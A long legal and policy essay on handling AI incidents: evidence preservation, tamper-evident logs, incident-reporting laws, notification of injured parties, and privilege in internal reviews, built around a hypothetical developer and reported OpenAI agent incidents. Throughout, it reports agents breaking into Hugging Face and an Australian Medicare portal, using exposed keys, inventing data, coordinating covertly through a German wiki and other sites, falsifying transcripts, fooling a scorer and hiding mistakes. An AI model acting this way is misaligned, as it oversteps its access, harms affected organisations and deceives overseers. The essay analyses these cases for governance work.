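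The estimate will be wrong if some steps took much longer than others. To measure the error, METR hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. Ten fell between known times, and METR's estimates for those were within a few minutes.

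The large test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and the test used only cases with other known times nearby. Even so, the worst prediction was about nine hours off. METR warns that estimates near the beginning or end of a transcript, or in long stretches without a known time, could be wrong by hours.

How much a timing error matters depends on the question. An error of 12 seconds is negligible if an investigator wants to know which day the agents broke into Hugging Face. It is too large if the investigator wants to know which of two agents had an idea first, because the board received more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of nearly two every 12 seconds. An error of several hours could put an action on the wrong side of a warning to staff, and so change whether the developer appears careless. A developer can avoid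 these errors by recording the time of each action in the transcript as it happens.

### The law on lost evidence

In US federal civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. In 2003, a New York federal judge held in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case, that a company must then suspend routine deletion and place a "litigation hold" on relevant documents. Northmere should do both as soon as it learns that its model has copied the hospital's files, without waiting for a letter from the hospital's lawyers. A letter like the one that fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI does, however, make it very hard to claim ignorance.

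Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act when a party loses electronic information it should have kept, but only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records.

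The judge may impose the harshest penalties only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then draw an adverse inference, tell the jury that it may or must draw one, or decide the whole case against that party.

Suppose Northmere's system deletes the transcripts of the May escape after 30 days. If Northmere carelessly forgot to turn off the deletion, the hospital could get only measures that repair the damage to its case. If a manager shortened the retention period the day after the hospital complained, a judge could find intent and let the jury assume that the transcripts were damaging to Northmere. The rule would give the hospital nothing if it could get everything it needed from another source, but that is unlikely because the hospital's own logs would not contain the model's reasoning.

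Before 2015, some courts, including the federal appeals court in New York, allowed adverse inferences for negligence alone. The 2015 amendment to Rule 37(e) ended this, partly because companies that feared sanctions were spending heavily on keeping data they did not need. The stricter test is fairer to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it also helps a dishonest one, because it is hard to prove why somebody let a log expire. The rule also covers only information that a party has lost, so a developer cannot be sanctioned under it for never recording the time of each action.

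### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how it had used their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including logs of chats that users had asked it to delete. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats, in which case the surviving logs would understate the copying.

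OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy commitments, because it normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The objection had merit, since someone who had asked ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the conversation had nothing to do with a newspaper's copyright claim. District Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless upheld the order in June 2025.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended the broad order. OpenAI no longer had to keep every new chat from September 26 onwards, but it still had to retain the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from accounts the publishers had identified.

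But the argument over the logs continued. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised chats. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had concealed evidence about how ChatGPT used their work (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers also accuse the company of destroying millions of chat histories, according to Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* in the New York Daily News, which is itself a plaintiff. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false".

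*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in August that it had not violated the preservation order. The proposed sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence. As of mid-September, the court had not decided whether OpenAI had infringed the publishers' copyrights, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*.

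An AI incident will rarely justify such a broad order. The publishers could not know in advance which users had received their articles, but a developer can usually identify the model, runs and dates involved and preserve only those records. It should choose a wide date range. Under a 30-day retention period, the note that an OpenAI agent left for other agents on May 12 would have disappeared from the logs well before the attack on Hugging Face began.

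### Tamper-evident logs

Even if a developer keeps everything, outsiders may suspect it of editing the logs. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes using hashes to address this. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different string. The developer's system would calculate a hash for each important record and register it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. The record itself would stay private. An investigator who later received the record could recalculate its hash and check whether it matched the registered one.

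Suppose Northmere's log shows that the model copied 400 files from the hospital, and the system registers the log's hash at 02:11. If a manager later changes 400 to 40, the log's new hash will not match the registered one. If the hashes do match, the investigator knows that this exact log existed by 02:11 and that nobody has altered it since.

A record can be false even if its hash matches. If the model copied 4,000 files but the log listed 400 from the start, the hashes would still match. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack put false entries in their own transcripts, and hashing those transcripts afterwards would only have preserved the falsehoods. A hash also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If Northmere deletes a transcript, the remaining hash can show that the record existed but not what it contained. Brömme suggests numbering the records and including the previous record's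 hash in each one, so that a gap in the sequence is visible.

If the developer alone operates the log, outsiders still have to trust the developer. An intruder who controls the logging software could also register a harmless record in place of the real one. Brömme recommends independent monitoring and dividing control of the system between different people. A trusted timestamping service could replace the blockchain. However, the paper describes one researcher's design and includes no test of its security or performance.

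The idea is still worth adopting for the most important logs. METR was unsure whether agents had altered old messages on the message board before the copy of July 20, and it could have checked if OpenAI had registered hashes of the package server's new entries every hour. The hashing software would have had to run on a machine that the agents had not broken into.

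## Notifying regulators, injured parties and the public

Once Northmere has secured its logs, it has to decide whom to tell that its model copied a hospital's files, and how soon. The hospital needs a warning so it can block further access. A regulator might want the model switched off, and other developers might want to check their own systems for the same weakness. Current AI reporting laws deal almost entirely with notifying the regulator.

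### What the law requires now

Three American states have passed laws requiring "frontier developers", the companies that train the largest models, to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

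The EU AI Act's duty to report "serious incidents" covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, adds reporting deadlines.

| Law | Who reports what | Deadline | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
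| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Much the same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The same four items as California | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General; in the 24-hour cases, also the police or a public safety agency |
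| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk: serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it: serious incidents | First report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | What happened, the harm, the cause and the response | The same as Article 55 |
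| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed in practice) | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | A first report may be incomplete | National authorities |

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. The EU has postponed the logging duties for these same systems, so Article 73 should have little practical effect until at least December 2027. The EU has not postponed the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

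The states require very little in an incident report. Under the Illinois law, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it, Northmere could comply by giving a date, a reason, a few plain sentences about the escape and a note that it was using the model internally. California exempts the reports from its Public Records Act, according to the copy of SB 53 published by the law firm Sidley. The public will get anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027, according to another law firm, Fisher Phillips.

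None of these laws requires a developer to tell the injured party. Data protection laws usually don't either, because they place the duty to notify on whoever held the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a hospital normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to tell its regulator, and it must also warn patients if the risk to them is high. The hospital can't do either while only Northmere knows about the breach.

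### Was the Hugging Face attack a "critical safety incident"?

The three states define the term identically. An event qualifies if it falls into any of four categories:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
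3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this definition to the Hugging Face attack shortly after OpenAI acknowledged it. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so only the fourth category could apply. They concluded that it arguably did not qualify, because it had to meet every element of that category and they had doubts about each.

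They were unsure about deception largely because they lacked evidence. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had also tried to hide what they were doing.

The August reports make deception much easier to establish. OpenAI acknowledged the agents' unauthorised channels, and the false transcript entries and METR's finding about the scorer both point to concealment. Deceiving the scorer looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring, even though the check the agents expected never ran. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that fooling an automated scorer is different from deceiving the company, but the scorer belonged to OpenAI and the agents expected it to catch cheating.

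The evaluation element is probably also met. Arnold and Llerena knew of nothing suggesting that ExploitGym was meant to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest element. SB 53 counts a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. Both happened in July. But the law also requires a link to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and Arnold and Llerena thought the attack was far from either. They also noted that most capability improvements make a model's actions potentially more consequential, so greater capability alone cannot be enough to meet this element.

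On the August evidence, the attack arguably qualifies, but a court could reasonably disagree, and that uncertainty is a serious defect in a reporting law. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it (text published by Counsel Stack), but OpenAI needed weeks of investigation to learn what the agents had done. A developer could therefore argue that it "discovered" the incident only when somebody read the transcripts and noticed the deception. Illinois's "reasonable belief" test makes that argument harder to sustain.

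Arnold and Llerena propose that the duty to report should depend on whether an event is likely to change what the government or public understands about the risks. An event might qualify because it was surprising or because it exposed a security failure. Deception would still trigger a report but would no longer be required for one. This would produce more reports, including many of little interest, but a developer could complete a four-item form with almost no effort. They would keep the narrower categories for more demanding disclosures and give an agency the power to revise the list.

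Under current law, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company investigates potential incidents and then analyses whether they meet the legal criteria for reporting. Outsiders may never learn that the company made a decision they could challenge, just as a defendant may never learn that a prosecutor withheld a memo.

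### OpenAI's report to the European Commission

OpenAI has also filed a report that the law may not have required. On September 7, 2026, the European Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about agents that took over a dormant German wiki. The Commission did not say when it received the report or which provision OpenAI filed it under.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI to file the report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Thousands of agent posts on an abandoned wiki do not obviously fit any of these. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises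 a disclosure framework within weeks*, found that the Code's deadlines for security breaches and serious harm do not clearly cover the wiki incident either.

This is probably right on the published facts, but the Commission has OpenAI's report and may know of effects that outsiders do not. The same argument would be weaker for the Hugging Face attack, because the Code specifically mentions serious cybersecurity breaches. Even there, OpenAI could argue that the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, and it never meant to release the model behind most of the attack.

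Hennis suggests why a company might report an event even when it is unclear whether it counts as a serious incident. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes filing less risky. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more, so defining the term narrowly would have been embarrassing.

Companies that signed the Code must take near misses into account when they identify risks, and a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework. But on Hennis's reading, a near miss does not by itself require a report to the AI Office.

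### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it will track, investigate and disclose cases of models behaving in ways it did not intend. No law required this. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could report several cases together.

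Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. According to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer, but OpenAI may issue an initial notice in the meantime. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can take it to senior leaders.

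Each report is supposed to explain what happened, whether it caused harm, how OpenAI found out, how far it investigated, what remains unanswered and what it plans to do, according to Financial Express. That is considerably more than the American states require. OpenAI released six reports with the framework:

| OpenAI discovered it in 2026 on | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 16 | Agents working together put files on public websites to share them, although the task told them to use only local files |
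| May 25 | Models exchanged messages through OpenAI's internal software repository, across training samples that should have been separate |
| May 25 | A model answered a question about lakes correctly, then uploaded its data to the internet so that it could cite a source, without telling the user |
| May 25 | A model used an exposed access key without permission to look for a county's earnings figures, failed to find them and invented some |
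| July 9 | During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models wrote instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes from users |
| August 9 | An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its work, including directions to ignore developer messages |

These dates are a good argument for reporting minor incidents quickly. OpenAI discovered on May 25 that models were passing messages through its software repository. If the 12-day limit had applied from then, the public would have known by about June 10, a month before agents used similar messages to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's incident response leaders, who were still unaware of the messages in early July, would also have learned of them from the published report. It can't be shown that an earlier report would have prevented the attack, but it would have given more people a reason to investigate the messages.

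The framework is weakest for the most serious cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI set no fixed timetable for complex investigations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them. OpenAI therefore has a deadline for reporting that an agent invented a county's earnings, but none for reporting that an agent broke into another company. A hasty report could expose a flaw that the other company has not fixed, which is a good reason to withhold details but not to leave the date open.

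OpenAI told readers not to treat the six reports as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the reports were also not a complete list of known cases and did not reflect the full severity of what the framework covers. CNA adds that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after others had reported them.

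Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, have disclosed similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. For now, OpenAI alone decides which category each case belongs in. It says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on a way to report incidents to the US government.

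### The Medicare portal

Six days before it published the framework, OpenAI notified the Australian government of an incident that was not among the six. An internal agent without the usual safeguards had been researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

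Emails and text messages tabled in parliament on November 23 record the notification in unusual detail. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The access took place on June 18 in universal time, the date the prime minister used.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally, after reviewing "billions" of past runs |
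| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff first see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 22 | OpenAI and Australian officials hold a technical meeting |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces the breach |

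OpenAI took 83 days to notify Services Australia. The first 54 days are easier to excuse than the last 29, because the company apparently did not know about the breach until it searched its old records. By August 12 it knew enough to write the incident down, and the portal still had a flaw that let outsiders run instructions on the server without a password. Services Australia could have fixed that flaw before the investigation was finished.

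The email was reasonably informative. It described the flaw, listed what the model had read, mentioned a test file the model had created on the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent it at 2.42 am to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. A company as large as OpenAI could have telephoned the agency or Australia's cyber security authorities.

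Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and how OpenAI gave notice, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*. The same report quotes a minister as saying that officials did not fully understand the agent's behaviour until the technical meeting. OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee hearing in Sydney in October, SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports.

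The government was slow too. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw and initially rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days. A designated recipient with staff on duty might have prevented this, but a notification law would not have.

The messages also show a conflict between the interests of the injured party and the public. On September 18, after reading about OpenAI's new framework, a ministerial staffer wondered whether the company would now disclose the breach. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to say nothing unless both sides agreed. He had a fair reason to want time, since his team was still checking the logs. But an injured party may also want to avoid embarrassment, so its preference should affect when the public learns of an incident, not whether it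 does.

None of the AI reporting laws in the first table would clearly have required OpenAI to notify Australia. The state laws require reports to state agencies, and nobody was hurt. The Australian government hopes to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and it would be sensible to include a duty to notify the owner of a compromised system.

### What English hospitals owe injured patients

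English healthcare has had such a duty for more than a decade. After an inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital, Parliament approved a duty of candour towards patients, now in Regulation 20 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014. Unlike the duty of candour in judicial review, it applies even if nobody goes to court. For National Health Service bodies, the duty arises when an unintended or unexpected incident in a patient's care appears to have caused, or could cause, death or at least moderate harm.

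The hospital must tell the patient about the incident, or the family if the patient has died, as soon as reasonably practicable. It must do this in person, give a true account of everything it knows at that point, explain what further inquiries it will make, and apologise. It must then provide a written version and the results of those inquiries. In 2020 a court fined University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust for failing to do this properly after a 91-year-old woman died following an endoscopy.

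If OpenAI had owed Services Australia this kind of duty, an email to a public inbox would not have been enough. OpenAI would also have had to tell the agency about the breach when it understood it, with whatever facts it had. The rule avoids much of the argument over California's definition, because a hospital does not have to decide whether the incident reveals a wider danger before telling the patient.

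The comparison is imperfect because a hospital knows who its patient is and usually how to reach them, whereas a developer may find stolen credentials without knowing whose they are. A patient is also unlikely to use the explanation to harm anyone else, but a leaked description of an unpatched flaw could help an attacker. A developer should therefore verify whom it is talking to and use a secure channel, neither of which takes a month.

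### Early notice and accurate notice

An early account is more likely to be wrong, and METR disputed OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack. Premature warnings also take up responders' time, and an agency that receives too many false alarms will start to ignore warnings.

A late account of an incident can be useless to the people who need it most. If Hugging Face had waited for METR's report before telling users to replace their access tokens, any stolen tokens would have remained usable until the end of August.

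The developer can avoid much of this conflict by reporting in stages, because people need different facts at different times. The injured party first needs to know what the agent touched and how to shut it out, which are usually the easiest facts to establish. The cause takes longer to find, but the injured party can change passwords without knowing it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach for regulators. Where a full report would interfere with containing the incident, the law could require a simple notice first and the details once the incident is over.

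Northmere's first message to the hospital might read:

> At 02:11 today our AI model entered your file server and copied about 400 files. We have stopped the model. It used the account "backup-2", which you should disable now. We do not yet know whether the files include patient records or whether the model left itself another way in. Our head of security is calling your duty manager, and we will send a written update by 6 pm tomorrow.

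The message makes no claim about why the model escaped, so later findings about the cause cannot make it false. It also separates what Northmere knows from what it doesn't know and commits the company to a time for the next update. Northmere could send a regulator a similar notice within 72 hours and tell the public once the hospital had fixed the flaw. If the hospital took too long, Northmere could still announce that an incident had occurred without naming the account or the flaw.

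Staged reporting only works if companies file the later reports. Under the EU Code, a company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved, and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under SB 53, a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. A Californian regulator could therefore be left with a first-week account that the developer knows is wrong. Changing "may" to "must" would be a small amendment, and it would let developers report early while requiring them to correct their mistakes.

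## Internal review compared with adversarial proceedings

A developer can correct its first account of an incident only if somebody keeps investigating, and the developer usually does this itself, through an internal review. Other industries also use litigation, in which opposing sides contest the facts in court, and protected safety investigations, in which a public body looks for causes and the law limits the use of its findings to punish or sue anyone. The middle column below describes how the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents.

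| | Internal review | Protected safety investigation | Litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fix the fault and limit the company's losses | Prevent another accident | Decide who is liable or guilty |
| Who sets the scope | Managers or the company's lawyers | The Board, within its statute | The parties' claims and the judge |
| Power to compel | Only over the company's own staff | Subpoenas and inspections | Subpoenas and court orders |
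| Cross-examination | None | Investigators question witnesses, but no opposing lawyer does | Yes, if the case reaches trial |
| Standard of proof | Whatever the company chooses | No courtroom standard; the Board states a "probable cause" | More likely than not in civil cases, beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones |
| Publication | The company decides | The Board normally publishes a report | Trials and judgments are mostly public, but settlements often are not |
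| Use of the result | Opponents can use it unless it is privileged | Nobody can use the Board's report in a damages suit | It binds the parties |

Suppose all three followed the escape in which Northmere's model copied a hospital's files. Northmere's engineers could start investigating within the hour, because they have the transcripts and the model, and they work with the people who built it. In two days they might find the faulty network rule that let the model out. They would be less keen to ask why their own managers did nothing about the February memo, which described a similar escape.

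The hospital's lawyer would ask that. She could question a manager under oath and confront him with his emails, though perhaps not until two years later. A safety board would check whether other developers had the same faulty rule, but she would have little reason to, since finding out would not win her client any money.

A civil court, a criminal court and a safety board can reach different conclusions from the same evidence without any of them being wrong, because their standards of proof differ. If the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that a contractor steered the model into the hospital, a civil court can hold him liable, but a criminal jury should acquit him. A safety board could recommend precautions that address both explanations. An internal review has no set standard, so its readers need to know how confident the reviewers were.

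### The German wiki

In September 2026, OpenAI's handling of the wiki incident it reported to the European Commission showed how much a review depends on who sets its scope. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into a message board. Starting in May, the agents exchanged tips on cheating at tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. The researchers who found the messages counted more than 15,000 edits, while AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages.

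The researchers thought that OpenAI had probably told the agents to search the web for answers without posting anything. But some early wikis, as Willison explains on his weblog, accept edits through GET requests, which browsers normally use only to fetch a page. When the site's moderator began deleting the messages in June, the agents made backup pages. One agent noticed that the moderator seemed to be going through the pages alphabetically, and directed the others to a page with a name starting with "ZZZ".

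The group that found the wiki included Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale. In late August the group was searching the public internet for signs of unauthorised agents. About half the agents on DseWiki had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the activity in the server logs came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

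Those visits support two people's statements to Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters published the story on September 4. According to Constantin, the company said in a post on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such information.

Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. A spokesperson responded that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". The sources are anonymous, and Reuters published no document that would settle the matter. Both accounts could be true, because a lawyer could support investigating the wiki and still oppose extending the investigation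 to other sites.

OpenAI also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. This is reasonable if the report is only about one break-in. But in both cases agents left messages for each other in places where they were not supposed to write, and anyone trying to explain that behaviour would have wanted to see both.

Five days after the first story, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) described the findings of six sets of outside investigators. One group counted 18 further sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, although Reuters could not verify each of them. OpenAI said it was conducting a broader review and had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted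 him.

The outsiders did well with the evidence available to them, because agents that write on public websites leave traces that anyone can search for. But the outsiders could not read the transcripts, so they had to guess what instructions the agents had been given, and Von Arx acknowledged that all the counts were incomplete. Only OpenAI could have established how many agents were involved and when its staff first noticed them.

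### What privilege protects

Lawyers often run internal investigations, partly because of legal privilege, the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers or material prepared for litigation. The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, learned that a foreign subsidiary had made payments to government officials to win business. Its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire, and lawyers interviewed them and other employees. The tax authorities then demanded the answers and the interview notes.

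A lower court had held that the privilege covered only senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court extended it to junior employees' communications with the lawyers, because junior employees often have the information a lawyer needs to advise the company.

The ruling does not protect the facts themselves. Suppose the engineer who wrote Northmere's February memo tells the company's lawyer about the earlier escape. The hospital's lawyer cannot make her reveal what she told the company's lawyer, but can ask her under oath whether the model escaped in February, and she has to answer. The memo isn't privileged if she wrote it to warn her manager. Sending a copy to a lawyer in May would not make it privileged, and the same is true of the agent's transcripts.

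In practice the privilege still helps the company. The tax authorities in *Upjohn* had a list of the employees involved and had already interviewed about 25 of them, so they could repeat the lawyers' work. The hospital might not know whom to ask, and by the time it found the engineer, she might have forgotten the details. The privilege also belongs to Northmere, so the company could later give her statement to a prosecutor without her consent.

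A company cannot always keep an investigation confidential by running it through lawyers. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million customers and applicants of Capital One, an American bank. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed an agreement under which Mandiant would do much the same work but report to them. The bank later shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without a lawsuit.

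The English case *SFO v. ENRC* had the opposite outcome. The Serious Fraud Office was investigating ENRC, a mining company, for suspected corruption, and demanded its lawyers' interview notes and its forensic accountants' work. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held that most of this material was privileged, because ENRC had reasonably expected a prosecution and had produced the material mainly to avoid or resist one. When no lawsuit or prosecution is expected, English law protects less than *Upjohn* does, and generally does not cover what a lawyer learns from employees whom the company has not authorised to seek legal advice.

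Under these rulings, Northmere's reports are less likely to be privileged if it investigates mainly to stop its model escaping again than if it investigates mainly to defend itself against the hospital. A cautious lawyer will therefore want the file to show that the inquiry was about the lawsuit, and may discourage staff from sharing the results with engineers who could use them.

### Separating the facts from the legal advice

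A two-track inquiry is a partial solution. Engineers and incident responders establish what happened and write a report that they expect outsiders to read. Lawyers, with their own experts if necessary, separately assess whether the company broke the law and what it might have to pay. The lawyers can use the factual report, but their own analysis stays privileged.

In 2013, hackers stole the payment card details of customers of the American retailer Target. One team from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also investigates breaches, examined the breach for the card companies, and a separate Verizon team helped Target's lawyers. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge let Target withhold most of the second team's work, partly because the financial institutions suing Target could learn how the breach had happened from the first team's work. But he ordered Target to hand over emails in which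 its chief executive had updated the board, because they contained no legal advice.

For Northmere, the factual track should cover the timeline, the cause, the people affected, and who knew about the February escape. If it left out who knew, the company could put every embarrassing question on the legal track and limit the factual report to a network rule. Northmere should therefore write down the scope before the work starts and send a copy to the regulator, if there is one. The lawyers should be able to correct errors in the factual report and remove privileged advice, but not remove findings.

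A clear factual report does make it cheaper to sue, which puts Northmere at a disadvantage even though the hospital is entitled to the underlying facts anyway. Few companies will accept that disadvantage voluntarily unless regulators or courts treat them better for it.

### How developers resist disclosure in court

If the hospital does sue, it may have trouble proving its case even where privilege doesn't apply. Cen and colleagues found that many cases about AI and other automated systems settle or fail before trial, often after a dispute over access to evidence. Companies cite trade secrets and cost, and also argue that their system was not responsible for the decision.

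Two homeowners sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that it scrutinised black customers' claims more closely. State Farm acknowledged using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools but said that employees made the decisions case by case. If a court accepts this, the homeowners may have to sue separately instead of as a group, and few people can afford to investigate two dozen tools. In a Canadian immigration case, the government described its software as a way of displaying information to officers. The court did not order access to the officers' working notes or to a risk indicator, and staff had deleted the relevant spreadsheets daily.

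Access can also be hard to use. In the newspapers' copyright case, OpenAI gave their lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. The newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching when all their programs and results on one machine disappeared. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper handling of the system. But developers are sometimes right to complain about the burden. The newspapers later asked OpenAI to admit or deny a list of facts that, by OpenAI's count, amounted to nearly 500 million separate requests.

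A claimant has even less chance if the developer is not a party to the case. If the hospital sued the contractor who was running the model, Northmere could rely on the stronger protection courts give to non-parties.

Under the three-part test that Cen and colleagues propose, a judge would first ask whether the claimant needs more access to prove her claim, and whether she could prove it with everything the developer has. If the answer to both is yes, the judge compares the access she wants with a baseline, the least access that would let her reproduce the elements of the claim. Her request passes if

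requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk.

The benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to get the same access independently. The risk is the developer's possible loss, weighted by its probability. Suppose the baseline is supervised use of Northmere's model, with a benefit of $2 million and a risk of $500,000, a ratio of 4. If the hospital instead wants its own copy of the weights, the benefit might be $20 million and the risk $40 million, a ratio of 0.5, so the request fails. Even when a request passes, the developer can offer a safer alternative that would prove the same thing.

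Substituting one kind of access for another is a useful idea, because the hospital may not care whether it proves its case with the weights or with the logs. The formula is less convincing, because Northmere would supply most of the figures for its own risk. It also has no sensible value for the transcripts of a past escape, which the hospital could not recreate with any amount of money and which may be the most important evidence in the case.

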